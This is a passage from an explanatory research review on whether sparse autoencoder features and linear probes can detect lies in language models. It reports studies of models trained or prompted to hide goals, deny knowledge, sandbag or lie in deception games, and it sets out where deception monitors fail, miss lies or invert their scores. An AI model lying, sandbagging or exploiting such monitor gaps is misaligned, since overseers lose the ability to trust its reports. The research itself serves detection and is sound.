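The answer is the same string in every row, so its wording can't separate the lies from the honest answers. In the bottom row, the model says something true that it believes is false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a "knowing falsehood", which it defines as a statement the model believes is false. The definition excludes misleading truths and doesn't require an intention to deceive.

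Other researchers use broader definitions. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) defines deception as any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead others for an advantage, so someone who changes the subject to avoid suspicion can deceive without lying. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) defines it as withholding information because a user said to, so "I can't tell you the word" is deceptive even though it may be true.

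The hard part is establishing what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence:

- The text the model has just processed clearly states the fact, as the shop's records do.
- The model reliably gives one answer when asked neutrally, and a different one under pressure.
- The model did well in training that it could have mastered only by learning the fact.

The records make the parcel example easy to label, but they also mean that a feature for contradictions between an answer and earlier text would be active in the same two rows as a feature for lies. To tell the two features apart, researchers need lies that contradict nothing in the text, and they need one of the other kinds of evidence to label those lies.

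Tests on models trained to deceive can mislead. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may still believe it is blue, may now believe it is green, or may have learned the reply as a reflex. They reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

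For some of their own models, they checked whether the hidden belief affected unrelated tasks. They trained one model to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, the model chose the feminine "contente", which makes sense only if it was using the belief. On new tasks of this kind, the two versions based on Qwen 3.6 27B relied on the gender from training 78% of the time on average.

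### The case for relying on a feature

To use a labelled feature as a lie detector, we need four premises:

1. Lies in different settings share some internal state.
2. The dictionary represents that state with one feature or a few.
3. The label leads to those features, and not to features for talk of deceit.
4. The features also respond in settings that nobody used to choose them.

The remedy depends on which premise is false. If lies share no internal state, no single detector will catch them all. If they do share one, but the dictionary splits it across features or fails to capture it, a probe trained directly on the activations might work. If only the labels are wrong, researchers could choose features by testing them on known lies instead.

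### Whether lies share an internal state

The best evidence comes from detectors that don't use an SAE, because they don't depend on what a dictionary contains. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026, Anthropic's alignment blog) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings that push models to lie, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied.

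The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer (0.5 is guessing). For the kinds of lie in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. For other kinds it reached only about 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking a model without the fine-tuning. Training on false denials of one ability helped detect deliberately bad play at chess, but training on factual lies didn't help detect lies in role-play. Surface similarity was a better predictor of which detectors would transfer than the researchers' categories of lie.

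These detectors may have learned the surface form of each setting because lies have nothing deeper in common. Some of the examples labelled as lies may also not have been lies. In one setting, the examples taught a model that starred answers were correct. It then chose a wrong answer with a star and justified it from the content of the question, without mentioning the star. If the process that writes the justification has no access to the real reason, the model isn't hiding anything. A model playing a company's press officer may hold different beliefs while in the role, so its statements may not be lies either. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels, about a quarter of them changed.

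A model fine-tuned to report its lies may still be unable to report all the information in its activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues read the activations directly with a probe. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, in which the false statements contradict either the transcript or well-known facts. After an answer, they usually add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", fill in "Yes" and then "No" as the model's reply, and use the difference between the probe's scores for the two replies.

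The probes transferred to lies that can't be detected from the transcript alone. In one comparison, two models with different hidden goals both denied having a goal that only one of them had. The researchers removed the models' written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same form. A probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995, which no detector could do from the text alone. The models' activations also differ because the models were trained separately, but the probe had learned from other falsehoods, so it is unlikely to have picked up that difference by chance.

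Among the eight models with hidden goals, the probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that hid its deliberately poor mathematics. Adding an example of the poor mathematics to the conversation raised that model's AUROC to 0.93. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model hadn't believed in its hidden goal until the example was added. The example may also have turned the model's denial into an ordinary contradiction of earlier text, which the probes had learned to detect.

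Another of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to enterprise customers. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials of this goal to those customers and 2% of its denials to users of the free version. The 2% rate is a serious failure if the model has one fixed set of beliefs, but the probe could be correct if the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users.

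Cooney and colleagues had less success with simpler probes. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on true and false facts fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on lies that came from fine-tuning. A probe trained on replies to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. This second probe still scored 0.85 when the model was prompted, rather than fine-tuned, to hide the user's gender, so fine-tuning itself probably made the lies harder to detect.

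Seven of the eight models that Hollinsworth and colleagues studied came from Cooney and colleagues' work. Hollinsworth and colleagues' better results may be due to more varied training data and to probes that read several layers and, in some designs, many tokens, but the two tests also differ in other ways. On these models, comparing how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" to the follow-up question worked about as well as the probes. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this comparison and 0.908 for the best-performing type of probe they highlight.

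The activations of large models often contain information about whether an answer is a lie. But a flexible probe can detect lies by combining a different clue for each kind, so its success is only moderate evidence that lying corresponds to a single internal state that a dictionary could capture.

### Whether a dictionary gives lying a few features

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained the same types of probe on Gemma 2 27B's activations and on the 131,072 SAE features computed from them. The training data was 1,000 examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and the tests used four other kinds of lie. The left half of the table gives the AUROC of a standard linear probe. The right half is for probes trained on the same kind of lie as in the test, which Moustafa and colleagues treat as an upper bound:

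| Kind of lie | Trained on other lies: activations | Trained on other lies: SAE features | Trained on the same kind: activations | Trained on the same kind: SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself in a persuasion game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
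| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The SAE kept most of the useful information, since the two columns in each half are nearly equal. But if it had isolated lying in its own feature, we would expect the probe on SAE features to transfer better to new kinds of lie, and it didn't. The upper-bound probes also read the model's state after a follow-up question, so training on the same kind of lie may not explain their whole advantage. They could use any of the 131,072 features, so we can't tell from their scores whether a few would be enough.

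Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether small numbers of features could detect a user's harmful intent, rather than lying. Like lying, harmful intent doesn't always depend on particular words. Some of their harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked only how many words it had. Some of the harmful prompts used jailbreaks, which are designed to get around a model's refusals.

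The best single feature could not separate even the training examples. About 20 features together separated them and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on new datasets and jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect on both. Further SAE training on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse on the new prompts, so the SAE must have lost some of the relevant information.

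The SAE may not be the cause of this. Smith and colleagues note that the model might not represent harmful intent as one concept, and that the linear probe might combine many. The same could be true of lying. But an SAE can also miss concepts that do exist. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in an artificial test.

An experiment on a Llama 3.3 70B model with a hidden objective suggests that the features might respond to the wording of an answer instead of to lying. It compared 3,573 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but one concealed the objective and the other admitted it. After correction for the number of tests, 43 of 65,536 features were more active on the concealing answers. One of these responded to phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another to praise for the user's question.

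Both are plausible ways of dodging a question, but they also appear in honest answers. The feature for praise also distinguished the answers in the original Llama model, which had no hidden objective, though the difference was about half as large. At least part of its response must therefore be to the wording of the answers rather than to an intention to conceal.

### What features with deception labels respond to

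In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) started from the feature labels. They gave models an invented transcript of a game in which the model secretly leads one faction and the other players demand to know which side it is on. Telling the truth would probably lose the model the game. All 38 models they tested lied at least once, although some had as few as two trials.

The individual features examined were all from Gemma and Llama models. In Gemma, features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate during most of the lies. The only feature that activated reliably was one for secrecy in interactions.

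We wouldn't expect a feature for misinformation in the news to activate during a game, so its inactivity doesn't count against its label. The inactivity of "deception and manipulation" is stronger evidence against its label, although a more specific feature might have absorbed some of the cases it would otherwise cover. The secrecy feature isn't clearly detecting lies either, because the game involves secret roles whether or not the player lies. To judge any of these features, we would need to compare their activations on lies with those on honest answers from the same game.

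The same study found clearer differences in an insider trading test when it used features regardless of their labels. But the features that best separated agreeing to trade from refusing had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". These labels describe topics, and a model can agree to a trade without lying about it.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had better results when they chose features by their behaviour. They used a text version of the game Among Us, in which a few impostors try to kill the other players, called crewmates, without being identified. They picked features that separated answers to factual questions under instructions to be honest or dishonest, then tested whether those features separated impostors from crewmates. These are some of the results:

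| Label | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| The assistant is being transparent about its limitations and uncertainties | 0.500 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

Someone who searched the labels for "lying" would have chosen the feature in the bottom row. Its score is far below 0.5, so the feature was usually more active for crewmates than for impostors. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it may respond when a text analyses deception, which would fit, since crewmates try to work out who is lying. If so, the label describes the topic correctly but would still mislead anyone who used the feature to find liars. Four features scored exactly 0.500, the score a feature would get if it were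 never active.

The two high scores are encouraging, but they measure the detection of impostors, not lies. The instructions tell each player its role, and most moves in the game aren't statements. A feature could therefore score well without detecting lies if it responded to the role or to a few words associated with it. Many of the candidate features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* responded to inserted tokens in a similar way. The linear probes from the impostor-game study show a smaller gap of the same kind, with an AUROC of 0.99 for deception and 0.94 for lying.

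Lim and colleagues found features with suitable labels in a transcoder for Qwen3-4B, but their prompts practically named the concept. A typical prompt gave the model a secret word, said it "needs to stay hidden", and then asked for the word. The researchers started from tokens such as "hidden", "private" and "confidential", followed the connections to features for secrecy, concealment or negation, and kept the 112 that changed whether the model revealed the word. The two most influential of the ten most common features were labelled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information".

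Those labels may well be accurate. But the model was openly following an instruction to keep something private, and a feature for that instruction won't necessarily respond to the false answer about the parcel. Even a feature that represents deception may not show who is deceiving whom.

### What happens when researchers change the features

Lim and colleagues then steered the ten most common features. Lowering them made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Raising them made the model withhold the word in only 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, and reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it. Since both raising and lowering the features can make the model reveal the word, some of that effect is probably general disruption. Lowering the features may also have stopped the model from acting on the word "hidden" in its instructions.

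Steering with features for actual lies mostly failed. DeLeeuw and colleagues tried more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model kept lying about its faction whether they raised or lowered them. Suppressing a feature for bananas with the same tool did stop the model from mentioning them, so the failure wasn't simply a fault in the tool. In Among Us, weak steering left impostors playing normally, and stronger steering made them hallucinate.

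This doesn't rule out using the features as detectors, since a feature can reflect a decision without causing it. A successful change to the output can also be less informative than it looks. *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* tested 15 features on a Llama model with instructions to sandbag, meaning to do badly on purpose. The measure was how much of the lost accuracy returned:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy with steering} - 15.6\%}{58.6\% - 15.6\%}$$

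The model scored 58.6% without sandbagging and 15.6% with it. The best features recovered about 25% of the difference, raising accuracy to about 26%, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Since the sandbagging score was below chance, the model must have been avoiding the right answers, and any change that disrupted the avoidance would produce about the same recovery. Features related to sandbagging or deception did only slightly better than unrelated ones, and a feature for Japanese emoticons also raised accuracy.

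### New settings and rare lies

A monitor has to work on lies that its designers didn't anticipate. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features help with this kind of problem in general. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had been on the front page, and compared probes on SAE features with five ordinary methods applied to Gemma 2 9B's activations.

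For each task, the researchers chose whichever method did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. Adding SAE probes to the options lowered average performance slightly, and they were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks. They didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or unbalanced, or when some had the wrong label. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

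One of those tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" after a change of language. The eight features that best separated the English examples included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the living room feature raised the AUROC on the new texts by 0.024. Readable labels helped here because they let the researchers discard an accidental association. But it's much less obvious which label to keep when the task is to detect lying.

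A probe can also get lies and honest answers the wrong way round when it is applied to a new kind of lie. In tests by Moustafa and colleagues, a standard probe on the activations of Mistral Small 3.1 scored between 0.13 and 0.14 on models' false denials of hazardous knowledge, because it consistently rated the honest answers as more deceptive. Reversing its ratings would have made it a fairly good detector, but someone monitoring for a new kind of lie can't know in advance to do that. The problem was less severe for SAE features in Gemma, which scored nearer to 0.5, and it also affected Gemma's ordinary activations.

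Wording can cause such reversals. Moustafa and colleagues describe work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues in which probes for truth failed when statements changed from affirmative to negative. "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" are both false, but a probe trained only on affirmative sentences may confuse falsehood with something else that changes when "not" is added. Such probes use no dictionary, yet like dictionary features they can respond to the surface string instead of its sense.

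A detector can also have a high AUROC and still miss many lies in use. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a linear probe for falsification by AI agents. The probe detected 56.8% of the episodes with falsification when its threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to give them on 1%.

Suppose a model makes 100,000 statements and 100 of them are lies. A detector that catches 19% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest statements would flag 19 lies and 999 honest statements, so only about 2% of the flagged statements would be lies. The detector might still be useful for choosing which transcripts people should check, but not for deciding that a particular answer is a lie.

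A detector's published performance can also depend on small details of the threshold. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold for an earlier deception probe by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive answers the probe caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

The agents in *AgentDecept* were Gemini models, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of what Gemini had done. Those activations can contain only what GLM could infer from the text, not Gemini's beliefs. The probe might therefore work well on falsifications that leave traces in the transcript but fail on the parcel example if the transcript didn't include the records.

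### Using features to find hypotheses instead

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs can be useful despite poor results in detection, because they are suited to discovering concepts that nobody had thought to look for. They consider SAEs less suited to acting on known concepts, such as detecting lies or steering a model towards honesty. Most of the negative results, including those of Kantamneni and colleagues, concern known concepts. When a concept is known, researchers can collect examples of it and train a probe on the activations, which contain at least as much information as the SAE features.

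Discovery has no such obvious alternative. For example, to learn what makes people click on headlines, researchers can find the SAE features that predict clicks and use their labels as hypotheses. They can then mark which headlines fit each label and check whether those headlines get more clicks. They no longer need the feature for this step, so it matters little if it missed some relevant headlines. A monitor keeps relying on the feature, so any lie the feature misses goes undetected.

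Google DeepMind's experience partly supports this. The team gave SAE research a lower priority because of its results, but SAE features did help them notice that their harmful and harmless prompts were formatted differently, such as by having brackets at the end. A probe could have used this difference as a shortcut. Kantamneni and colleagues also found dataset problems with SAEs, but could get similar results with simpler methods. SAEs may therefore be useful for discovery more because they are convenient than because they can find things other methods can't.

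Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may not persuade people who care mainly about known concepts, and that SAEs may yet prove useful for those concepts too. Lying is a known concept, so their argument supports research on SAEs but not a monitor that relies on a "deception" feature.

A feature labelled deception could still help a lie-detection monitor indirectly. The 43 features for concealment suggest that a model concealing something may praise the question or use stock phrases about being an AI, and researchers can test that by counting those phrases in new answers. Checking whether an answer is a lie is harder than checking whether a headline fits a label, because an annotator can't tell just by reading the answer. Researchers would first need independent evidence of what the model believes, such as its answer to the same question without pressure or the gender it chooses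 in a French translation.
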